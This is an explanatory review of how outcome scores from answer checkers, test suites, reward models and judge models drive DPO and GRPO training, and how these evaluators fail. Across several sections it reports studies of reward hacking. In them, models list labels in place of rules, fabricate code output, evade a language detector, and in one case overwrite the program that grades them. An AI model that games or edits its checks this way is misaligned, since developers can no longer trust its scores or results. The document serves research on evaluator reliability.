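# Rule-based and model-based outcome scores in preference training, and how judge models are gamed

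## How a score on an answer becomes a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This teaches it to continue a document, but not necessarily to answer a question well. Developers therefore add a later phase, post-training, in which the model writes answers and receives a signal about which are better. Preference training is the part of post-training that works from such comparisons. In its early form, people read two answers and picked one, which is expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a single human comparison at about a dollar or more, and one from a strong model at less than a cent. Programs and models now do much of the scoring, but they make mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit.

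Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action. An outcome score is a number or verdict on a finished answer rather than on its separate steps, and an evaluator is anything that produces one. Some evaluators are checkers, ordinary programs that compare an answer with a known one or run tests on it. Others are judges, language models instructed to give a verdict.

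### From one prompt to one update

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) breaks a round of training into four steps. The policy samples several answers to one prompt. An evaluator scores each answer. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. An update then changes the policy's parameters so that above-average answers become more probable and below-average answers become less probable.

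In one of Lambert's sample prompts, the task is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and only one ends in 77. Of the others, some include 1 as a prime and give 78, one omits 2 and gives 75, and one leaves out 19 and gives 58. A checker extracts the final number from each answer, compares it with 77, and returns a score of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for each of the other seven.

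The algorithm receives only those eight digits. A score of 0 covers several hundred tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and does not show which line contains the arithmetic error. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are two ways of turning such scores into changes in probability.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked chosen and the other rejected. Eight answers make 28 possible pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) studies which pairs to send to human labellers, because labels cost far more than extra answers do. With a checker, labels are nearly free, but a pair shows a preference only if its two scores differ. The example therefore yields seven usable pairs, each with the 77 answer as chosen and one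 of the wrong answers as rejected.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the policy on such pairs by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_c) - \beta\, h(y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset $D$ of pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before this training began. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps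 the policy close to the reference model.

The quantity $h(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of answer $y$, on a logarithmic scale. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss on any pair is $-\log\tfrac12$, or about 0.69. Suppose some updates raise the log-probability of the 77 answer by 2 and lower that of a 78 answer by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the input to $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would also fall if both answers became less probable, provided the log-probability of the rejected one fell more.

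The loss comes from a standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their underlying rewards. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of earning high reward while staying close to the reference model. They show that any policy that is optimal for that goal satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

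where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share the $Z$ term, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it, and what remains is the expression inside the loss. DPO therefore fits a reward function and a policy in one go, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The gradient also carries a weight that is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In the example it starts at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.38 by the time the loss reaches 0.47.

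The scores only determine which answer is preferred and which is rejected. Their values don't enter this loss, so a pair of answers scored 1 and 0 trains the policy exactly as it would if the scores were 0.81 and 0.80.

### The GRPO advantage

GRPO keeps the numbers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the work that introduced the method, turns each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better an answer did than its siblings:

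$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ the score of answer $i$, $A_i$ its advantage, and std the standard deviation of the group's scores. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) In its simplest form, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

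where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ points in the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it away. The full method also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference model. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

In the example, the mean score is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is 0.331. The accepted answer gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about 2.65, and each rejected answer gets about −0.38. On an easier prompt, where six of eight answers are accepted, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted answer then gets 0.58, and each rejected answer gets −1.73.

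| Accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

(Software that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gives 2.47 and 0.54 in place of 2.65 and 0.58.)

A rare success gets the strongest push, which is desirable on hard problems if the verdict is right. When all eight scores agree, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. Such a prompt gives DPO no signal either, because no two answers differ in score. Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. Lambert explains that it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, but this weakens the signal from the one answer that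 solves a hard problem. Without the division, the lone success above would get an advantage of 0.875 and each of the six successes 0.25.

### What one false acceptance does

Now suppose the checker searches the whole text for "77" instead of extracting the final number. It would accept one of the wrong answers, which correctly adds the eight primes to get 77 but then includes 1 as a prime and ends with 78.

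Under GRPO, the group now has two accepted answers. The correct answer's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.73, so it is reinforced about a third less. The wrong answer's advantage rises from −0.38 to 1.73, and its claim that 1 is prime is reinforced as strongly as the sound arithmetic before it. A false acceptance can do more harm on a harder prompt. If all eight answers are wrong, an accurate checker gives each a zero and the policy does not change. If the checker wrongly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

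Under DPO, the number of usable pairs rises from seven to twelve, and six of those have a wrong answer in the chosen slot. The rejected answer in each of the six is also wrong, so these pairs train the policy to prefer whichever kind of wrong answer gets past the checker. The most useful comparison, the correct 77 against the near miss, is lost because both now score 1. A pair can prefer a wrong answer to a correct one only if the checker also marks a correct answer wrong, perhaps one that spells out "seventy-seven", which can then land in the rejected slot opposite the 78.

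The methods also differ in when the answers are produced. In its basic form, DPO is offline. The answers and their labels exist before training starts, so one bad pair doesn't lead to more. GRPO is online, so each round draws its answers from the updated policy. If the checker wrongly accepts a pattern, the policy becomes slightly more likely to write it in the next round, and each new instance is rewarded again. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including false positives.

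### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Its recall is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Its precision is the share of accepted answers that are right.

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, depends on the policy as well as the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If half of the policy's answers are right, precision is about 95%. If one answer in eight is right, precision drops to 72%. On prompts where the policy succeeds one time in fifty, it drops to 27%, so most of the answers that training reinforces are wrong, even though the evaluator's recall and false positive rate are unchanged.

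Both kinds of error weaken the signal even when they strike at random. Rad and colleagues work out the expected gap in advantage between a right answer and a wrong one under GRPO with scores of 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{wrong}] = \frac{\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

With a perfect evaluator and a policy that is right half the time, the gap is 1 / 0.5, or 2. With 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, it shrinks to 1.6. If recall and the false positive rate are equal, the gap is zero and the scores are unrelated to correctness. This formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being marked correct. The careless checker breaks that assumption because its mistakes follow a pattern that a policy can learn to exploit.

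A developer can detect such mistakes only with a verdict from outside the training loop. The training score, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the score that the policy is optimised for. A gold label is a more trusted verdict that the developer keeps out of training and uses to check the training score. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment in which the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B was trained to write short programs. The training score came from a second language model that judged whether each program would pass its unit tests, and the gold label came from running those tests. A judge with 4 billion parameters had slightly higher recall than one with 30 billion but lower precision. The best reward was 0.704 with the smaller judge and 0.871 with the larger. High recall was evidently not enough, though the comparison cannot separate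 the effect of false positives from that of false negatives. Whether a score counts as gold depends on how it is used. Unit tests are the gold label in this experiment but the training score in many others, where gaps in the tests become the problem.

### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as the phenomenon in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward "leads to poor performance according to the true reward function". They also give a formal test for whether this can happen. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected score under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

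$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by one measure and is a deterioration by the other.

In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense because it never ranks a worse cleaning job above a better one, though it sometimes gives the two the same score. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. The careless checker is also hackable, since it scores a policy that does the sum properly and gets it right 60% of the time below one that writes out every whole number up to 100 and commits to none of them.

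Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every policy that chooses its actions with some probability, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when one of them is constant and so provides no training signal. However, a hackable pair will not necessarily be hacked in practice. Training visits a small part of the space of policies and may never reach the harmful ones, and the researchers call their definition conservative. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

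*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines hacking for judge models. It treats a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and some noise. Hacking occurs when training increases the bias part while true quality stalls or falls. Including stalls is sensible because a run that raises only the score has wasted its compute, even if the policy is no worse than before. In practice, the score and true quality often rise together for a while before they diverge.

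### The range of evaluators

Evaluators differ mainly in how much of their scoring standard is fixed in advance and readable by a person, and how much is encoded in a model's parameters.

| Evaluator | What it holds the answer against | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | One known final answer | Right or wrong |
| Test suite | Inputs with known correct outputs | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed |
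| Rubric marked by a judge | Written, weighted criteria for that prompt | A weighted total |
| Judge with a reference answer | A known answer, compared by meaning | A verdict or grade |
| Judge without a reference answer | Its instructions and its own knowledge | A verdict, a grade or a choice between two answers |
| Scalar reward model | Patterns learned from past preferences | One number |

The order in the middle is loose because a single rubric can mix criteria that need very different amounts of judgment. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt about a museum exhibit in which one criterion asks for exactly five artefacts and another for engaging language. A judge can check the number of artefacts almost mechanically, but has to rely almost entirely on its own judgment to score the language. At the far end, a scalar reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces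 a single number, trained to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. It can rate an answer to any prompt, but it doesn't explain its scores.

Evaluators further down the table can score more kinds of answers. A reward model can easily score a poem, for which exact match is useless. The drawbacks are harder to generalize about. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based evaluators often rejected right answers, while model-based ones were more accurate on fixed sets of answers but more vulnerable to hacking once training began. Test suites, which are also rule-based, tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong code. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of an evaluator's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

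DPO and GRPO can each use rule-based or model-based scores. *DeepSeekMath* pairs DPO with a rule that checks the answer, and GRPO with a trained reward model whose training data came from that kind of rule. Many later projects run GRPO directly on a checker's verdicts.

The literature uses the term "rule-based reward" in two senses. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) applies it to the programmatic accuracy and format checks used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), the rules are statements about an answer, such as that it contains judgmental language, and a language model decides whether each one is true. This second kind of reward relies on a judge model and can inherit its errors, so evidence that program checks resist gaming does not apply to it.

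## Scoring with fixed rules: answer checkers and test suites

The evaluators with the most explicit rules are answer checkers for mathematics and test suites for code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on the scores these tools produce.

### How a maths checker reaches a verdict

A maths checker scores a page of reasoning by comparing two short expressions, the final answer and the reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides this task into extraction, normalisation and comparison.

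Extraction finds the final answer. The policy is usually prompted to put it inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame, and the checker reads the text between the braces. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the extraction method can move a model's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Normalisation removes meaningless differences in typing, such as extra spaces or the dollar signs around a formula. Comparison then decides whether the two expressions are equal. One of the checkers that Xin examined makes up to three attempts, from strict to lenient. It first compares the two strings character by character. If they differ, it evaluates both as numbers and allows a relative difference of 0.0001. If that also fails, it uses SymPy, a computer algebra library, to try to show that they are equivalent. With a reference answer of 1/2, string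 comparison accepts "1/2" and numerical comparison accepts "0.5". Expressions like $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ need the algebraic check because they have no single numerical value.

### How a test suite scores code

A test suite scores code by running it. In MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short exercises, each task has a description in English and about three tests. Each test calls the policy's function on one input and compares the result with the correct output.

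Some projects give a score of 1 only if every test passes. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* instead use the share of tests passed, so a program that passes two out of three scores 0.67. A program that fails to run scores 0, and an answer without a properly marked code block scores −0.25. When no program in a group passes every test, partial credit can still give GRPO different scores to learn from, whereas all-or-nothing scoring would give every program a zero.

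A pass shows only that the program is right on the inputs tested. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the three test lists are [1, 2, 3], [5, 8, 9] and [2, 4, 7]. A program that returns the last element passes all three.

### The case for rules

Rules take little compute, which matters in online training because every round needs thousands of verdicts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) scored 8,192 answers per round in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, later retitled *From Accuracy to Robustness*. A judge has to run a language model for each answer. Xin obtained more than 300,000 checker verdicts on five machines without graphics processors.

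Most rules are also deterministic and open to inspection, so a developer can trace a strange score to a particular line of code and fix it. A checker isn't trained on data and scores only the extracted answer, so a confident tone or a flattering phrase doesn't affect the result.

A policy can game a test suite without tricking the compiler if the tests check less than the developer wanted. Some researchers nonetheless conclude that rule-based rewards are close to immune to gaming. Gupta and Joshi cite a training method, PRIME, whose developers call exact match unhackable, and a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal argue, correctly, that a policy cannot trick a compiler.

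### Right answers that checkers reject

The commonest fault of maths checkers is strictness. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets, had several models answer them, and used the language model GPT-4o to label the answers. (Two people who labelled 200 of the answers agreed closely with GPT-4o.) They then ran three widely used open-source checkers on the answers of one strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Precision was 99% or higher throughout, so an accepted answer was almost always right. Recall was lower:

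| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The 86% average recall that the researchers highlight is for Verl, the weakest of the three checkers. Even the better two rejected at least one in nine right answers on Skywork-OR1, the hardest dataset for all three. The datasets also favour rule-based checkers, because the answers are short and the makers mostly chose problems that rules could check. Gupta and Joshi report that the recall of such checkers falls to between 35% and 58% on general science questions.

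Many of the rejected answers differ from the reference only in form. In one problem, the reference is π/4 and the model answers 45°. In another, which asks how many points of intersection the diagonals of a polygon have, the reference is the binomial coefficient $C_n^4$ and the model writes it out as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. Units cause similar trouble, as with "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A programmer can add a rule for each case, but there is no obvious limit to the number of cases.

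Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged about 92% on answers from two strong reasoning models and was much higher on answers from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to complicated problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers are the hardest for rules to match. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject a growing share of right answers as the policy improves.

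Some failures come from trivial differences in formatting. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, and gave the rewrites to four checkers. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For Math-Verify in its default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. It could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. A different configuration of the same library disagreed with the default on half of the pairs. Xin did not weight the rewrites by how often models produce them, so these acceptance rates do not estimate recall in training. Math-Verify's default configuration accepted 80% of the rewrites, while Huang and colleagues measured 93% recall on real answers. Still, these formatting failures are common and easy to fix, so they are worth looking for before a long run.

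Rejecting correct answers during training lowers the model's final scores noticeably but moderately. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the verdicts of Math-Verify, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 39.8 to 55.1. In a run where a small judge model rechecked the answers Math-Verify had rejected, the average reached 58.3. Part of that difference arose because the benchmarks were also graded by rules. With GPT-4o as the grader, the two runs scored 58.4 and 60.4. Gupta and Joshi summarise a similar result from the TinyV project, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct and that repairing such rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

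### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Maths checkers sometimes accept wrong answers, though this is rarer. One of Xin's checkers uses a relative numerical tolerance, so the permitted error grows with the size of the answer. When the reference was below 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one. For references of 10,000 or more, it accepted every such answer on which it returned a verdict, for example 10,001 for a reference of 10,000.

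A policy has to be almost right to benefit from that, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a gap that lets a policy skip the task. In each problem, the policy gets a description of eastbound and westbound trains and must give a logical rule that explains the difference. If train 0 has a red car and goes east while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker applies the proposed rule to the same trains and compares the resulting labels with the true ones. An answer that merely states "train 0 is eastbound" also passes, because it produces the right labels.

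To separate the two kinds of answer, Helff and colleagues rename the objects and check the same answer again. For example, train 0 becomes train t1, and its red car gets a new name but stays red. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names no longer matches anything. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. This method, which they call isomorphic perturbation testing, needs no access to a model's parameters or reasoning.

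Each model received 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows some of the results at the two harder levels.

| Model | Shortcuts on 250 medium tasks | Shortcuts on 250 hard tasks | Hard tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 7 | 2% |
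| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

With the original checker alone, GPT-5 Nano would appear to solve about 77% of the hard tasks and rank above GPT-5, a much stronger model. Some of the shortcuts were disguised. For example, GPT-5 once wrote a list of trains in the form of a rule, with conditions that named individual cars.

Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to RLVR because none of the models trained without it took a shortcut. The comparison is suggestive at best, since OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models and the researchers had to presume it. Models trained with RLVR also don't always take shortcuts. Two OLMo-3 models took none, and nor did GPT-5 Mini at low reasoning effort. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer than OLMo-3, took 13.

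Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one on the original checker's verdicts and one on the renamed check. In the run with the original checker, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's reward kept climbing while the renamed check's reward levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. In the run with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. This was one run per checker in one narrow domain, but it shows that a policy can learn to game a deterministic program with no learned parts.

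The renaming check catches answers that list the eastbound trains by name, but an answer could still pass by giving a full description of each eastbound train's cars, because renaming doesn't change their colours or lengths. Such an answer would be no more of a general rule than the list of names.

### Test suites that accept wrong code

Developers rarely have a complete check for code. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. An audit like this shows that the tests have gaps, but not what happens when a policy trains on those tests.

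*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares training with small and large test suites. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its criteria in advance. Two groups of training runs used the same 250 MBPP tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. One group's reward came from the original MBPP tests, about three per task, and the other's came from MBPP+, a set of automatically generated tests with about 105 per task. The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO for 400 steps, with five seeds in each group. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 other tasks, using the larger kind of test suite.

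The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on held-out tasks the policies trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand that a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable, and the interval's upper bound was about half that. The results for two other small models also fell within this margin.

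The result is careful but limited, because both groups improved by less than 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks and less than 2 on the other benchmark. That left little improvement for bad rewards to undo, and a loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of it.

Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that the weak tests had wrongly rewarded according to MBPP+, and 48% of them (interval 36% to 61%) contained real bugs. Most of the rest failed MBPP+ because of faults in its tests or limits on running time. Before training, Zhang also drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the weak tests failed MBPP+. This share predicted where wrong rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

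The policy did not learn to exploit the gaps. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was about the same at the end as at the start, and it did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with the two other models. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. Since GRPO reinforces all accepted programs in a group equally, the reward favours wrong programs over correct ones only if every accepted program is wrong. In the main experiment, this happened in about 12% of the groups with any accepted program.

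The problem is much worse if the policy can edit the tests. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

### Errors that slow learning and errors that misdirect it

The theory of noisy checkers starts with errors that strike at random. Rad and colleagues describe training on one prompt by the probability $p$ that the policy gives a wrong answer. Under GRPO with scores of 0 and 1, they derive

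$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive or zero, so the sign of $J$ fixes the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer and eventually die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Take a checker with 86% recall that accepts 1% of wrong answers. $J$ is 0.85, and when the policy is right half the time it improves about 86% as fast as it would with a perfect checker.

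Experiments broadly agree with the theory that the final result is equal given enough training time, but a run often ends before the slower policy has caught up. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the tests for Python tasks so that $J$ was 0.3. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy scored 20.8 with clean tests, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives, so false positives did more harm at the same $J$.

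How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested inverting every test result for all the answers to a prompt. This reverses the advantages, so if it happens with probability $q$, the average signal is $(1-2q)$ times the clean one. At 30%, the average signal is 40% as strong and still points in the right direction. The measured loss was within 1 percentage point for rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%, although the 95% interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting the results for individual answers lowered the score more. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise.

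Tolerance for reward noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

Real checkers, however, make systematic errors. They reject the same notation and accept the same bad program every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such errors by building them into an otherwise perfect checker for decimal addition and subtraction. They trained two models, which got about 20% of answers right at first and about 90% after training with the perfect checker.

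| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random acceptances or rejections, at rates of 20% and 50% | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true value | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
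| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

Systematic rejections did limited harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected English, one model began answering in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then received a useful signal again. But if a checker rejects every answer in some field, the policy can't avoid rejection and has nothing to learn from in that field.

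The two trigger words differ in what the policy writes along with them. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of a mostly correct calculation. Once every answer earned full reward, the reward could no longer drive improvement, but what the policy had learned was still sound. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote computer code instead of doing the sum and then made up the code's output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the true advantage of all answers that contain a pattern. A frequent pattern tends to cause a stall if its average is positive and a collapse if it is negative. Rare patterns with a negative average usually disappear before they do damage.

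A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse results, probably because it pushed the policy to guess consistently too high or too low. When they used the perfect checker on one step in ten, training that would have stalled was only delayed. They had to use it on every other step to prevent a collapse.

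Zhang's weak test suites did little measurable harm even though they systematically accepted wrong programs. The most likely reason is that each gap belonged to one task. A wrong program that passes the tests for sorting a list doesn't help with the next exercise, so the policy had no general trick to learn. By contrast, "Python" worked on every sum, and listing the trains worked on every train problem. Each wrong reference answer also affects only one prompt, and the harm grows gradually as more references are wrong. In work by Zhu and Kang that Gupta and Joshi cite, replacing references with a model's own wrong answers lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

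A checker that rejects some right answers mainly wastes computation, but one that accepts wrong answers following a pattern the policy can reproduce across prompts can redirect the whole run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during such training is in general not enough even to detect wrongly accepted answers. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the update.

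## Scoring with a learned model: reward models and judges

A rule-based checker needs a short answer to compare or a program to run. Most requests to a language model, such as those for a summary, a letter or medical advice, produce neither, so a reward model or a judge model has to score the response.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

Developers train scalar reward models on preference pairs. The usual objective, as Wu explains, comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies DPO. If $r$ is the reward model's score, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the labeller's actual choice:

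$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose an untrained reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 0.4 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is −0.6, so the model assigns the labeller's choice a probability of 35%, and the loss is 1.04. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other. If the scores reach 1.3 and 0.5, the probability is 69% and the loss is 0.37. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.65 to 0.31. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training.

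Only the difference between the two answers' scores enters the reward model's training loss. Scores of 10.4 and 11.0 would give the same loss as 0.4 and 1.0, so a score of 1.3 means nothing by itself. This doesn't matter in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify small differences. In a group of two answers with scores of 0.80 and 0.81, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if a checker had rejected one and accepted the other. Reward model scores rarely tie, so the policy gets a full-sized update even when the difference is noise.

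A preference label also doesn't record why the labeller chose an answer. If the winning answers in the data share a superficial feature, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers with that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, the labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then built test pairs that isolated five stylistic features. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

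Reward models trained on general preferences can be weak at recognising correct answers. In *VerifyBench* (2025), Yan, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They tested four general-purpose reward models that had scored 88% to 93% on a popular preference benchmark. These models ranked the right answer higher only 62% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

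### How a judge gives a verdict

A judge needs no new output layer. The developer writes instructions, adds the prompt and the answer, and asks for a verdict. Usually the judge reasons in text and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as "correct", a grade out of ten, or the letter of the better of two answers, which a short program extracts. Writing out the reasoning may help the judge find an error, and a developer can read it afterwards. But Yan and colleagues point out that generating a judgment can take about as much computation as generating the answer. Grades in text are also coarse, so every answer in a group can get the same grade, which gives GRPO no signal.

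Another method uses the judge's internal scores in place of its text. At each step, a language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. The developer asks whether the answer is correct and reads the logits of "Yes" and "No" at the position where the verdict would begin. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of "Yes" is

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma(\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}).$$

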